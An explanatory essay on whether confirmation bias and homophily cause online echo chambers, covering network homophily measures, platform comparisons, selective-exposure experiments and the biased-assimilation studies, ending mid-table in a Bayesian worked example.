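# Confirmation Bias and Homophily as Causes of Online Echo Chambers

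## What an echo chamber is and what might produce it

An echo chamber is a network of people who mostly encounter views they already hold and who discount voices from outside. Much of the term's academic use comes from a 2008 book by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied American conservative media such as Rush Limbaugh's talk radio show and described an enclosed media space that magnifies the messages inside it and shields them from rebuttal. Researchers now apply the term mostly to social media, where people choose whose posts they receive and software ranks those posts. People may create echo chambers themselves because they like agreement and the company of similar people, or platforms may create them by ranking posts to hold attention and finding that agreeable posts hold it best.

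The second suspicion has its own term, "filter bubble", which the activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined in 2011. It means a narrow information diet that automated personalization produces without the user shutting anything out. Many people have since used the term interchangeably with "echo chamber".

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that this conflates two conditions. An epistemic bubble is missing relevant voices, as in a filter bubble or a circle of friends who happen to read the same newspapers. In an echo chamber, members may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Limbaugh's listeners constantly heard about the mainstream press from a host who told them why it was corrupt. The group's shared beliefs include reasons to dismiss everyone else, so members discount opposing arguments before hearing them.

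The two conditions call for different remedies. Nguyen argues that exposure to the missing information can pop a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber, because its members expected outsiders to say such things. He allows that a real community can have features of both to varying degrees. The distinction also complicates measurement, because most social media data record what people see or whom they follow, and very little records whom they believe.

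### Confirmation bias and homophily

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) follows the psychological literature in dividing it into biased search, interpretation and recall. Someone who suspects a vaccine is dangerous might search for its side effects, dismiss a reassuring trial as too small, and a month later remember only the one patient who fell ill. Selective exposure is biased search in choosing what to read, watch or click.

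Homophily is the tendency for connected people to be more alike than chance would produce. In *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) reviewed most of a century of research on it. They kept an older distinction between status homophily, which is likeness in such things as race, age, religion, education or occupation, and value homophily, which is likeness in attitudes and beliefs. Both kinds can matter for political echo chambers because, as McPherson and colleagues point out, values often derive from social position. A network sorted by religion and education will therefore be partly sorted by politics too, even if nobody in it chose friends for their politics.

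### One post, one reader

Suppose a reader favours rent control, and an economist posts an article arguing that it shrinks the supply of flats. The reader might fail to read the article at any of three stages.

The first is following. Leaving aside posts that a platform inserts from strangers, the article can reach her only if she follows the economist or follows somebody who shares it. If nearly everyone she follows favours rent control too, it probably never enters the pool of posts available to her. Then comes the ranking algorithm, the system that selects and orders what she sees. A chronological feed would show her the newest posts first. A ranked feed puts near the top whatever the system predicts she will respond to, and if she has passed over such articles before, this one sinks. Last, she sees the headline and either opens the article or scrolls on. (If she does open it, biased interpretation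 and recall still stand between the argument and her opinion, but by then the question is what she believes and no longer what she meets.)

In an invented example, half of all posts about rent control on the site oppose it. The accounts she follows share 1,000 posts on the subject, and 300 of them oppose it. The algorithm shows her 200 of those posts, including 50 opposed, and she opens 20, including four opposed. The opposing share falls from 50% on the site to 30% among the accounts she follows, 25% in what the algorithm shows her and 20% in what she opens. The biggest drop comes from whom she follows, but an analyst who started counting from her pool of 1,000 posts would miss it and report that the algorithm and the reader had each removed five percentage points. How much of the narrowing happens at each stage on real platforms has to be measured, and the answer depends a good deal on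 where the measuring starts.

The stages also strengthen one another. The algorithm uses her 16 clicks on agreeable posts to predict her next ones, so tomorrow's feed may hold fewer opposing articles. Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which offers a user whatever similar users liked, and so they rely directly on homophily. The platform may suggest that she follow the people whose posts she opened. If she does, the pool will contain less opposing material for the algorithm to rank. Alatawi and colleagues describe this as a loop in which recommender algorithms, human psychology and homophilous networks reinforce one another.

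If the loop works as described, narrowing may appear at one stage but be caused by another. A tilted feed may mostly reflect a reader's past clicks, but the reader chose those clicks from posts the algorithm had already selected. Separating the two effects requires changing one part of the loop while leaving the others alone, because one day's feed can't show which is responsible. The loop also doesn't determine how far the narrowing goes, so the reader might settle at 20% opposing articles or at 2%.

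### Measuring homophily against chance

A tie is a link between two people or accounts, such as a friendship or a follow. The share of ties that join two people on the same side is a simple measure of political homophily, but it is misleading when the sides differ in size, because a large group will have many internal ties even if its members choose their contacts at random.

Suppose a network has 100 accounts, 60 on the left and 40 on the right, and each has ten ties, for a total of 500. If accounts connected at random, a tie would join two accounts on the left with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and two on the right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 52% of ties would be same-side by chance. In general, if one side is a fraction *f* of the population, the chance share is *f*² + (1 − *f*)². If 400 of the 500 ties are in fact same-side, the share is 80%, which is 28 percentage points above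 chance, and the network is clearly homophilous.

In a network of 90 left-wing accounts and ten right-wing ones, random mixing would produce 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, same-side connections. The same 80% would therefore mean that people in this network connect across the divide very slightly more often than chance predicts. For this reason, Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, call the raw share unreliable for comparing networks of different composition.

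An index that the sociologist James Coleman published in 1958 puts the excess on a fixed scale. For each group, it is the share of members' ties that stay inside the group minus the group's share of the population, divided by the largest value that difference could take. An index of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means no contact with the other side. In the 60–40 network, suppose 250 of the ties join two left-wing accounts, 150 join two right-wing ones and 100 cross over. If each internal tie is counted once for each end, the left-wing accounts have 600 links in total, and 500 of those, or 83%, go to other left-wing accounts. Their index is (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.58. The index for the right-wing accounts is also about 0.58.

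The simple chance formula assumes that both sides have the same average number of ties per account. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) gives the more general version, which weights each group's size by the share of all ties its members send. If the 60 left-wing accounts sent 80% of the ties, chance would produce 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% same-side ties instead of 52%. Using simulated networks with a known degree of homophily, *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) shows that if the two groups are equally active, Coleman's index comes out too high for the larger group and too low for the smaller one.

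Correcting for chance can matter a great deal. In one study of American schoolchildren that McPherson and colleagues describe, third-graders had two thirds as many cross-race friendships as chance would produce, and by middle school the figure had dropped to a tenth. But when people have more ties to similar others than chance would produce, the excess may reflect whom they had the opportunity to meet, in classes, clubs or workplaces that were already sorted, rather than whom they preferred. McPherson and colleagues warn against reading their chance-corrected category as a measure of choice.

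### Four platforms compared

In *The echo chamber effect on social media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021) looked for political sorting on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. They used more than 100 million pieces of content from over a million active users. Reddit is a forum divided into communities based on shared interests. Gab is a lightly moderated site similar to Twitter, and it had almost no left-leaning users in these data.

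The researchers first gave each user a leaning, which was the average score of the content the user had posted or endorsed. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, they scored content by the political slant of the news outlets it linked to. On Facebook, they used likes. In the vaccine data, for example, a like for an anti-vaccine page counted as +1 and a like for a pro-vaccine page as −1. They then built a network of users for each platform. Two users were connected if one followed the other on Twitter, if one replied to the other on Reddit, or if both had commented under the same post on Facebook or Gab.

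Their measure of homophily compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of that user's neighbours in the network. To measure how information spreads, they simulated it with a model from epidemiology. One user starts with a message and passes it to neighbours with a fixed probability, and each person who receives it may pass it on before eventually stopping. The researchers then averaged the leanings of everyone the message reached. If left-leaning users reach left-leaning audiences and right-leaning users reach right-leaning ones, information is circulating among people with similar leanings.

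Both measures showed strong sorting in the Twitter data on abortion and the Facebook data on vaccines. Users' neighbours tended to share their leaning, and simulated messages mostly reached like-minded users. Reddit and Gab each showed a single cluster, left-leaning on Reddit and right-leaning on Gab, and the audience a message reached did not depend on the sender's leaning. Because the topics differed across platforms, Cinelli and colleagues also compared Facebook and Reddit on news alone, using the same classification of outlets to score users on both. They found that users still split into separate groups on Facebook but not on Reddit.

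Cinelli and colleagues leave open how to interpret their results for Reddit and Gab. Either these platforms do not sort their users, or each platform is one large echo chamber. Their measures cannot distinguish these possibilities. If almost everyone on a platform leans right, almost every tie will join two right-leaning people by chance, whatever anyone prefers. Comparing users within a platform therefore misses any sorting that happened when they chose the platform.

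They conclude that platforms organized around social networks and news feed algorithms favour echo chambers. That may well be right, but Facebook and Twitter differ from Reddit both in how people connect and in how posts reach them, and a comparison of four platforms cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The simulation has no ranking algorithm, so the sorting it shows comes from the pattern of ties. But algorithms also influence the ties, since two people can comment under the same Facebook post only if both came across it. The data contain no evidence about trust, so in Nguyen's terms the study finds the conditions for a bubble but does not show whether there is also an echo chamber.

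### How many people live in one

Studies of whole media diets have much less alarming results. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a Reuters Institute literature review, estimates that between 6% and 8% of the British public are in politically partisan online news echo chambers. In a 2020 survey cited by the review, people in seven countries reported which news outlets they used. About 2% of people in Britain used only left-leaning outlets, and about 5% used only right-leaning ones. In most of the other countries, about 5% of people used only outlets that leaned in one direction, and the share exceeded 10% only in the United States. In all seven countries, more people used no online news than used only partisan outlets.

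Software logs of people's browsing, which avoid the unreliability of memory, give similar figures. In these logs, 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters were in like-minded news echo chambers during the 2019 British election. The Reuters Institute finds no support for filter bubbles, since people who reach news through search engines and social media generally see slightly more varied sources than they would seek out themselves. But that is compared with a low starting point, as the median person in Britain uses just one online news source a week.

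Reviewers have noticed that whether a study finds echo chambers tends to depend on its method. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, examined 129 studies and found that those based on homophily and computational analysis of social media often support the echo chamber hypothesis. They also report that in an earlier review of 55 studies, *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, the studies that found echo chambers used digital traces of behaviour, while those that found none relied on self-reports. Whether researchers track one platform or everything a person reads seems to matter more than whether they use traces or self-reports, since browsing logs are also traces and they show few closed news diets.

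The findings of network studies and surveys of media diets fit together fairly well. Someone can be deep inside a partisan cluster on Twitter and still watch the BBC every evening. That person would count as part of a homogeneous cluster in a network study but as well supplied with other views in a survey of media diets. The studies also cover different populations, since Cinelli and colleagues studied people active on contested subjects, while the surveys sample the public. In 2021, 31% of people in Britain said they used Twitter, about half of them for news. Even if a third of those news users were in closed clusters and read nothing else, they would make up only about 5% of the public.

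The sceptics' figures are still open to question. They count only information diets that are entirely one-sided, so a person who reads nine partisan articles for every neutral one passes as diverse. More seriously, they don't measure distrust. Someone who follows the mainstream news to scoff at it has a varied diet but, on Nguyen's account, may be a model member of an echo chamber. A small minority may also have more influence online than its size suggests, since, as Alatawi and colleagues note, people in echo chambers produce and consume more content about their cause than outsiders do. Still, the evidence is strong that most people do not have closed information diets, and any account of what causes echo chambers has to explain why clusters are common while full enclosure is rare.

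### The claim that people are harder to fix than algorithms

Alatawi and colleagues divide the causes of echo chambers into the bias of recommender systems and internal biases such as confirmation bias and homophily. They write that the internal biases are "immensely challenging to mitigate", whereas researchers have put great effort into correcting recommenders. They therefore concentrate on recommenders, and their conclusion is hopeful because they think these systems can also break up the echo chambers they have created.

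The survey never compares recommender systems with human nature on a common measure. Its conclusion names recommender systems as the main reason echo chambers form, but an earlier passage cites a Facebook study in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to limit their contact with opposing content. Recommenders may be easier to correct, because a company can change its ranking code overnight but not human nature. If the Facebook study is right, though, correcting them could also achieve less.

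The evidence on remedies is also mixed. Fact-checkers drew toxic replies from the people they corrected, and warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones look more credible, but prompts to think about accuracy showed promise in early results. For algorithms, the survey reports that adding about 1% of specially made data to a recommender's training set halved the polarization of its recommendations but made them less accurate. That is a large effect for a small change, but it is limited to what the recommender shows. The reader who favours rent control would see more articles against it in her feed, but she might not read them.

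## Experiments on what people choose to read

Psychologists were studying whether people will read articles that challenge their views long before news feeds existed. In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger published a theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions. A smoker who believes that smoking causes cancer may feel this discomfort, as may someone who has just bought a car and keeps thinking about the advantages of the one she rejected. The smoker could relieve it by quitting, but finding an article that casts doubt on the cancer research takes less effort. Festinger therefore expected people who had committed to an opinion or decision to seek information that supports it and avoid information that contradicts it.

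*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes how psychologists usually test whether people prefer to read what they agree with. Participants first state an opinion, on abortion for example, or make a decision, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. The researcher then shows them the titles or summaries of several articles on the subject, typically half on each side, and asks which they would like to read. Picking more agreeing articles than disagreeing ones is called selective exposure. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose between a speech for heredity and a speech for environment. Most chose the speech they agreed with.

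In 1965 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports and found that experiments contradicted Festinger's prediction about as often as they confirmed it. They accepted that audiences outside the laboratory are often one-sided, but in that review and another in 1967 they doubted that a preference for agreement was the reason. A trade union official, for example, may hear arguments for unions all day because of where she works, without having chosen them over the arguments against. Freedman and Sears called this de facto selectivity. According to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*, they held that education, occupation and social connections account for most one-sided audiences, and that people's agreement with what reaches them is incidental. They also thought that people often choose information because it is useful,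 whichever side it favours.

If they were right, homophily would explain much of what is usually blamed on confirmation bias. The union official might willingly read the other side if she had colleagues who sent it to her.

### Ninety-one studies combined

Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies, with just under 8,000 participants, and found a moderate preference for agreeing information. Every study let people choose between agreeing and disagreeing information, so a shortage of opposing articles cannot explain the result. The average preference was *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference in people's interest in the two kinds of information divided by the spread of individual responses. The researchers found no sign that journals had distorted this average by leaving weak results unpublished.

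Hart and colleagues convert *d* into choices by approximating the odds of choosing the agreeing item as *e* raised to the power 1.81 × *d*. A *d* of 0.36 gives odds of 1.92 to 1, so when people must choose between two articles, about 66% of choices go to the agreeing one, compared with 50% if there were no preference. For political subjects the average *d* was 0.46, which gives about 70%. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people will seek out the other side close to one time in three.

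People with a preference of this size read fewer opposing articles, but they still read some. Suppose the reader who favours rent control has a feed in which a quarter of the articles oppose it, and she is 1.92 times as likely to open an article that agrees with her as one that disagrees. About 15% of the articles she opens will then oppose rent control. The shortage of opposing articles in her feed limits what she reads from the other side more than her own preference does.

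The values of *d* also varied widely across the 300 separate groups of participants that Hart and colleagues analyzed, from −1.50, a strong preference for the opposing side, to 3.32. The researchers therefore looked for conditions that strengthen or weaken the preference for one's own side. The figures below come only from studies that compared different levels of the same factor, and the last column uses the conversion above.

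| Factor | Level | *d* | Agreeing choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information more useful for the task at hand | Agreeing | 0.54 | 73 |
| | Both equally | 0.19 | 59 |
| | Opposing | −0.39 | 33 |
| Commitment to the opinion or decision | High | 0.43 | 69 |
| | Low | 0.15 | 57 |
| Confidence in the opinion or decision | High | 0.19 | 59 |
| | Low | 0.53 | 72 |
| Connection to the person's values | High | 0.80 | 81 |
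| | Low | 0.33 | 65 |

Usefulness is the only factor in the table that reversed the preference. In a 1964 experiment, some participants expected to debate an opponent and others expected to set out their own view. Confident participants who expected a debate preferred the opposing articles, because they needed to know what they would have to rebut. So people may read the other side without being open to it. Someone arguing about politics online, for example, might read many opposing posts to find claims to rebut.

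Commitment and confidence had opposite effects on what people chose to read, although the two often go together in everyday life. People who had defended a view in front of others, or put a lot of effort into it, had a stronger preference for material that agreed with them. Confident people had a weaker preference, presumably because an opposing article threatens them less. Partisans who never read the other side's arguments may therefore be less confident than they sound.

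In their main analysis, Hart and colleagues found that people preferred information they agreed with about as strongly on issues where being wrong would have real consequences for them, such as health or a choice of career, as on issues without such consequences (0.39 and 0.35). In a second statistical model, the preference was stronger on issues with consequences, but that difference disappeared once they controlled for how closely the issues were connected to people's values. Wanting to be right seems to weaken the preference only when the opposing information is clearly useful for something the person is about to do.

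Experiments most often offered two articles on each side, and people's preference for articles they agreed with also grew as the number increased. In four studies from 2008 that Hart and colleagues include, the preference was stronger with ten items than with two in all seven comparisons. In six of the seven, people who saw only two items leaned towards the opposing one. The preference may therefore be stronger on social media than in the typical experiment, because a feed offers far more items.

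The average may not apply to social media users because of who took part. University students made up 84% of the groups, and they showed a weaker preference than the few other groups. About 95% of the groups came from North America or Germany. PsyPost's *Partisan news habits strikingly more common in the United States* describes a later experiment with more than 600 people each in the United States, Japan and Hong Kong. Participants had 90 seconds to explore a mock news site while researchers recorded what they clicked and how long they read. Americans strongly preferred articles that agreed with their view of their leader, and this pattern was much less common in Japan and Hong Kong. The subject of the news also matters. In *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, an eye-tracking study of Chinese readers, agreement was not the main influence on what people chose when they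 cared little about the subject.

Hart and colleagues' results show that Freedman and Sears were wrong to doubt that people prefer information they agree with, but largely right about usefulness. The results don't show how much availability matters in ordinary life, because the experimenters controlled what was available. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, using data on what one publisher's readers actually read. The researchers classified each reader's leaning on economics, globalization and the environment, then isolated changes in the supply of opposing articles that were not caused by the reader's own tastes. On all three subjects, opposing articles made up a larger share of what people read when the publisher supplied more of them.

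The researchers conclude that the data reject confirmation bias, by which they mean that readers screen out opposing articles however many there are. That is a far stronger bias than anything seen in the experiments. Someone who picks the agreeing article 66 times in 100 will still read more opposing articles when more of them are available. The result is therefore good evidence that availability matters, but it does little to rule out a preference for agreeing articles. A German study of attitudes to refugees, *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, found that people's ideology predicted how selective they were. Its researchers argue that availability could explain this only if the media had been full of extremely negative views on asylum.

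### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

Two different motives could produce the 66 choices in 100. Reinforcement seeking means being drawn to agreement, and challenge avoidance means steering away from disagreement. When choosing one item means leaving the other, as with the mothers and their two speeches, both motives lead to the same choice, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart. On social media they could lead to different behaviour. A reader who only seeks agreement will tolerate opposing posts as long as she sees enough that she agrees with, whereas one who avoids challenge has a reason to remove the people who post them from her feed.

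To separate the motives, Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, recruited 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, AlterNet on the left and WorldNetDaily on the right. In early 2005 each of them chose an issue (gay marriage, social security reform or civil liberties) and saw the headline, source and a short excerpt for each of five current news stories about it. They ticked as many as they wanted to read, then rated how much support they expected each story to contain for their own side and for the other side. News stories often quote both sides, so a story could score high on both ratings, and Garrett could estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

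Participants ticked 58% of the stories. According to Garrett's model, one more point of expected support, on a scale from 2 to 10, would raise a 58% chance of selection to about 64%. One more point of expected challenge would lower it to about 57%, a difference that might be due to chance. After choosing, participants had 15 minutes to read, and the software timed them. They did not abandon stories that turned out to challenge their views. Each additional point of challenge they found in a story was associated with about 9% more reading time, compared with 2% for each point of support. Garrett notes that people may linger over an opposing argument to look for flaws in it, so the extra time does not show that they were persuaded.

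The participants were much more partisan than most Americans. Garrett argues that this strengthens his case, because if even these readers show little aversion to the other side, ordinary readers probably show no more. That seems reasonable, but the design is weakened by having participants rate the stories after choosing which to read. Some may have expected to find support in a story because they had already chosen it.

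With a list of five stories, Garrett also had no way to record whether people avoided unwelcome news by reading less news. Petrova (2026), in *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news*, reports research finding that Americans change both how much news they read and what kind, depending on whether the day's headlines favour their party. Some of that change could be challenge avoidance.

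Garrett also limits his conclusion to stories that mix viewpoints. If people had to choose between an outlet that almost always agreed with them and one that almost always disagreed, he expects they would choose the first.

### What likes can show

Facebook pages often present a choice of that kind. Researchers who analysed 1.2 million users in Italy between 2010 and 2014 were more pessimistic than Garrett and considered challenge avoidance the main factor. They collected likes on 39 pages that promoted conspiracy theories and 33 that reported science, and scored each user by the formula (*x* − *y*) / (*x* + *y*), where *x* is the number of likes for conspiracy posts and *y* the number for science posts. A user with 19 conspiracy likes and one science like scores 0.9, and one who has liked only conspiracy posts scores 1.

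Roughly 759,000 of the users had scores close to the conspiracy extreme, and 244,000 had scores close to the science extreme. Their friends tended to lean the same way. The researchers attribute this division to challenge avoidance. Within each camp, people tended to stay with a handful of favourite pages even when their like-minded friends were active on several others, which the researchers attribute to reinforcement seeking.

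The division is striking, but the data don't show directly that anyone was avoiding anything. A user who never likes science posts may find them threatening or dull, or may never see them because none of her friends share them and Facebook's algorithm has learned not to show them. Reinforcement seeking alone could produce the same scores if people liked what pleased them and ignored the rest. The formula also inflates the number of extreme scores, since anyone who liked only one post in five years scores 1 or −1. Garrett's sample was much smaller, but his evidence about motive is better because he knew which stories people had turned down and what they expected to find in them.

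Likes probably exaggerate how one-sided people's reading is. They usually signal approval, so a user who reads conspiracy pages every day to argue with them, but likes none of the posts, gets the same score as a user who has never visited one. Clicks are a little better because people also click on things that annoy them, but a click doesn't show whether the person was looking for support, curious or looking for an argument. Without a record of what else was on the screen, neither measure can separate preference from availability, an objection Freedman and Sears raised in the 1960s.

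The same problem affects a much larger study of ordinary news. *Selective exposure shapes the Facebook news diet* (Cinelli, Brugnoli and colleagues, 2020) analysed the likes of 14 million users on the pages of 583 news outlets over six years. Even users who had given more than about 300 likes had spread them over only about ten outlets on average. This was fewer than chance would produce. When the researchers reshuffled the likes at random, keeping each user's total the same, users ended up with more outlets. However, users with more than about ten likes had already covered nearly all of the 91 topics in the data, and random reshuffling reproduced their spread of topics quite closely. People seem to pick a few sources and then take whatever subjects those sources cover.

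Cinelli and colleagues interpret the small number of outlets as evidence of selective exposure, though they allow that limited attention and Facebook's ranking may also contribute. They did not measure whether the outlets shared their users' politics, and a person might stick to ten pages out of habit or because they cover her town. The results are as consistent with loyal readers who are indifferent to politics as with readers who choose sources they agree with and trust them on everything.

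### Picking a headline is cheap

The selections people make in laboratory experiments, as with likes, may be a poor guide to what they read. In *Expressive News Preferences*, Noh (2026) asked 1,280 Americans to select headlines about gun control. Those who did not expect to read the full articles afterwards chose significantly more headlines that agreed with their views than those who did. Noh's explanation is that picking a headline can be a way of expressing an identity, and that people do this more when they won't have to read the article. But asking people to imagine that others would see their selections made no significant difference, so any signalling may have been mainly to themselves.

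This matters for the figure of 66 in 100, because many of the studies behind it counted the titles people chose, not what they went on to read. It may matter even more for likes, which don't commit a person to anything. Garrett's participants expected to read, which may partly explain why they showed so little aversion to the other side.

Online, people also choose from lists that put articles in a particular order and show numbers such as likes and shares. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) tested how much these features influence choices compared with political agreement. They showed 370 Americans a list of ten articles on each of four subjects, and participants picked one article from each list. Every headline was labelled left, centre or right. The researchers randomized the order of the articles and, for 204 of the participants, also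 displayed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares.

Their model scores each article by adding three terms: one for the combination of the reader's political stance and the article's, one for the article's place in the list, and one for the logarithm of its likes. The probability of a click is *e* raised to that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all ten articles. In the fitted model, moving an article from the bottom of the list to the top multiplies its chance of a click by about 2.5, and swapping the lowest like and share counts for the highest roughly triples it. This is consistent with the raw clicks, of which 21% went to the article that displayed the most likes and 7% to the one with the fewest.

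Political stance also influenced choices overall, although the effect was not statistically significant for immigration. Like counts alone predicted clicks better than stance did, but this doesn't show that people care more about popularity than about agreement. The researchers had exaggerated the differences in like counts to make them more noticeable. The stance part of the model also requires 20 estimates, while like counts require one, which puts stance at a disadvantage in prediction with only 816 clicks to learn from. The stance part also measures more than agreement, because it would pick up a general liking for centrist articles.

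The experiment does show that a platform can change what people click without changing their opinions or the articles on offer. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite an experiment by Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood, published in 2014, that had a more dramatic result. When Messing and Westwood displayed other people's endorsements beside news stories, partisans chose their own side's sources no more often than they would have by chance.

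## The death-penalty experiment and biased interpretation

Endorsements may get a partisan to open an article from the other side, but she can still conclude that it is badly argued. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested how people judge evidence they dislike. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, 24 in favour and 24 against.

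The researchers invented two studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one concluding that it does and the other that it doesn't, and had each student read about both. One study compared crime rates in several states before and after they adopted capital punishment, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers also varied which method went with which result, so a better method could not by itself explain any tendency among students to give higher ratings to the study that supported their view.

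The student first read a card giving only a study's result and said how far it had changed her views, on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the method and some criticisms of it. She then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained her ratings in writing, and again reported any change in her views. Then she did the same for the other study.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated this procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents of capital punishment. Their results closely match the original results, though the reported changes are larger, perhaps because people answered with online sliders.

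| Average on a scale from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for capital punishment after both | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both times, each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, by between two and four points. This is called biased assimilation, which means judging evidence as stronger when it supports one's view. After reading the same two studies, the two sides also said their views had moved further apart. Lord and colleagues concluded that social science "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

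In 1979 the split appeared mainly after the students had read the criticisms. A result card on its own moved both groups towards the result. After reading the criticisms, supporters reported a shift towards capital punishment whichever study they had just read, and opponents reported a shift against it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, offer a possible explanation. They found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and consequently judge them weaker. But in 2014 the groups had already split after the result cards, so the criticisms can't be the whole explanation.

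### If everyone saw the same posts

Biased assimilation could keep a platform's users divided even if they all read every post in an identical feed, so that their contacts, a ranking algorithm and their own clicks had no effect on what they read. Suppose a post that a reader agrees with moves her two steps towards its conclusion, while a post she disagrees with moves her only one, because she finds it weaker. Of 100 posts about rent control, 60 oppose it. A supporter moves 80 steps towards rent control and 60 steps away, so she ends up more in favour than she began. An opponent moves 120 steps against it and 40 towards it. The supporter would become less supportive only if more than two thirds of the posts opposed rent control.

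People in this network hear all sides but discount opposing views, as in Nguyen's echo chambers. The platform can't stop them from doing this by changing the feed.

The example depends on the assumption that people who rate a study poorly also learn less from it. The ratings don't show that, because someone can call a study weak and still become a little less sure of her view. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) considers the term "biased assimilation" somewhat misleading for this reason.

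### Asking people whether they have changed

The evidence that the students moved apart comes from their own reports of how their views had changed. A student who wants to make her position clear may report a shift towards her own side even if her view hasn't changed. The experiment also had no comparison group, because everyone read one study supporting each side.

Guess and Coppock's replication was one part of a larger experiment that avoided both problems. They randomly assigned 287 supporters and 395 opponents of capital punishment to read different pairs of reports: two finding deterrence, two finding the opposite, one of each, or pairs that included inconclusive reports. Participants gave their views on seven-point scales in an earlier survey and again after reading the reports. People who read two reports finding deterrence believed in it more than people who read two reports against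 it, by about one point among both supporters and opponents. The effect on support for the death penalty was smaller, about 0.7 of a point among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

The people who read one report on each side provide the closest test of the 1979 claim. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty finished slightly more convinced that it deters crime than people who read two inconclusive reports, by about 0.3 of a point, although the difference among supporters could be due to chance. If the evidence had polarized them, the opponents would have finished less convinced. Yet when asked, these same people said that they had moved apart.

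The other two experiments gave similar results. In one, 1,169 people watched a pair of videos about the minimum wage. Compared with seeing one video on each side, seeing two in favour of an increase raised the minimum wage people wanted by $0.60 an hour among those who had started out opposed and $1.40 among those already in favour. Two videos against an increase lowered it by $0.70 and $1.70 respectively. The third experiment, on gun control, took place soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, and most of its effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In the clearest result, evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant.

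This pattern, in which opposed groups shift their views in the same direction after seeing the same evidence, is called parallel updating. Coppock finds it in a long series of experiments on many policies. In one of them, Republicans and Democrats recruited online read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul supporting a flat tax. Support for the tax rose by 1.1 points among Republicans and 0.5 among Democrats on a seven-point scale. Effects in these experiments are usually small, around five percentage points, and a third to a half remains after ten days.

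Parallel updating doesn't bring people's views closer together, though. If 60% of one group and 30% of another support a policy, and an article raises both figures by five points, the groups are still 30 points apart. People in a network could respond to a great deal of evidence this way and remain as divided as before.

Other researchers have found some polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that it is a real but infrequent result of reading mixed evidence. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reported it for gun control and affirmative action, especially among people who already held strong views. Coppock objects that Taber and Lodge let their participants choose which sources to read. Participants mostly chose sources on their own side, so each may have moved in the direction of what they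 read. In that case, selective exposure would explain the polarization without biased interpretation.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their averages could hide some people who moved away from the evidence. They also suspect that evidence could drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other. Much of political social media fits that description, and one experiment with opposing tweets did report such a backfire. Coppock's claim excludes messages about which groups support a policy. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill, for example, usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Social media posts often combine evidence with a message of this kind, because readers can see who shared them.

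### Two readers and one report

Even if people rarely polarize, they rate evidence more highly when it agrees with their beliefs. The usual standard for judging whether this is irrational is Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds a person gave a claim before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the belief.

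Suppose a research institute publishes a report concluding that rent control shrinks the supply of flats. Before reading it, the reader who favours rent control thought there was a 30% chance that this was true, and her neighbour thought 60%. They disagree about whether the institute is honest or slanted, but they agree that an honest institute would reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and that a slanted one would conclude that rent control shrinks supply 90% of the time, whatever the truth.

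| | Reader | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the institute is honest | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of this report if the claim is true | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of this report if the claim is false | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.10 | 3.46 |
| Belief in the claim before the report | 30% | 60% |
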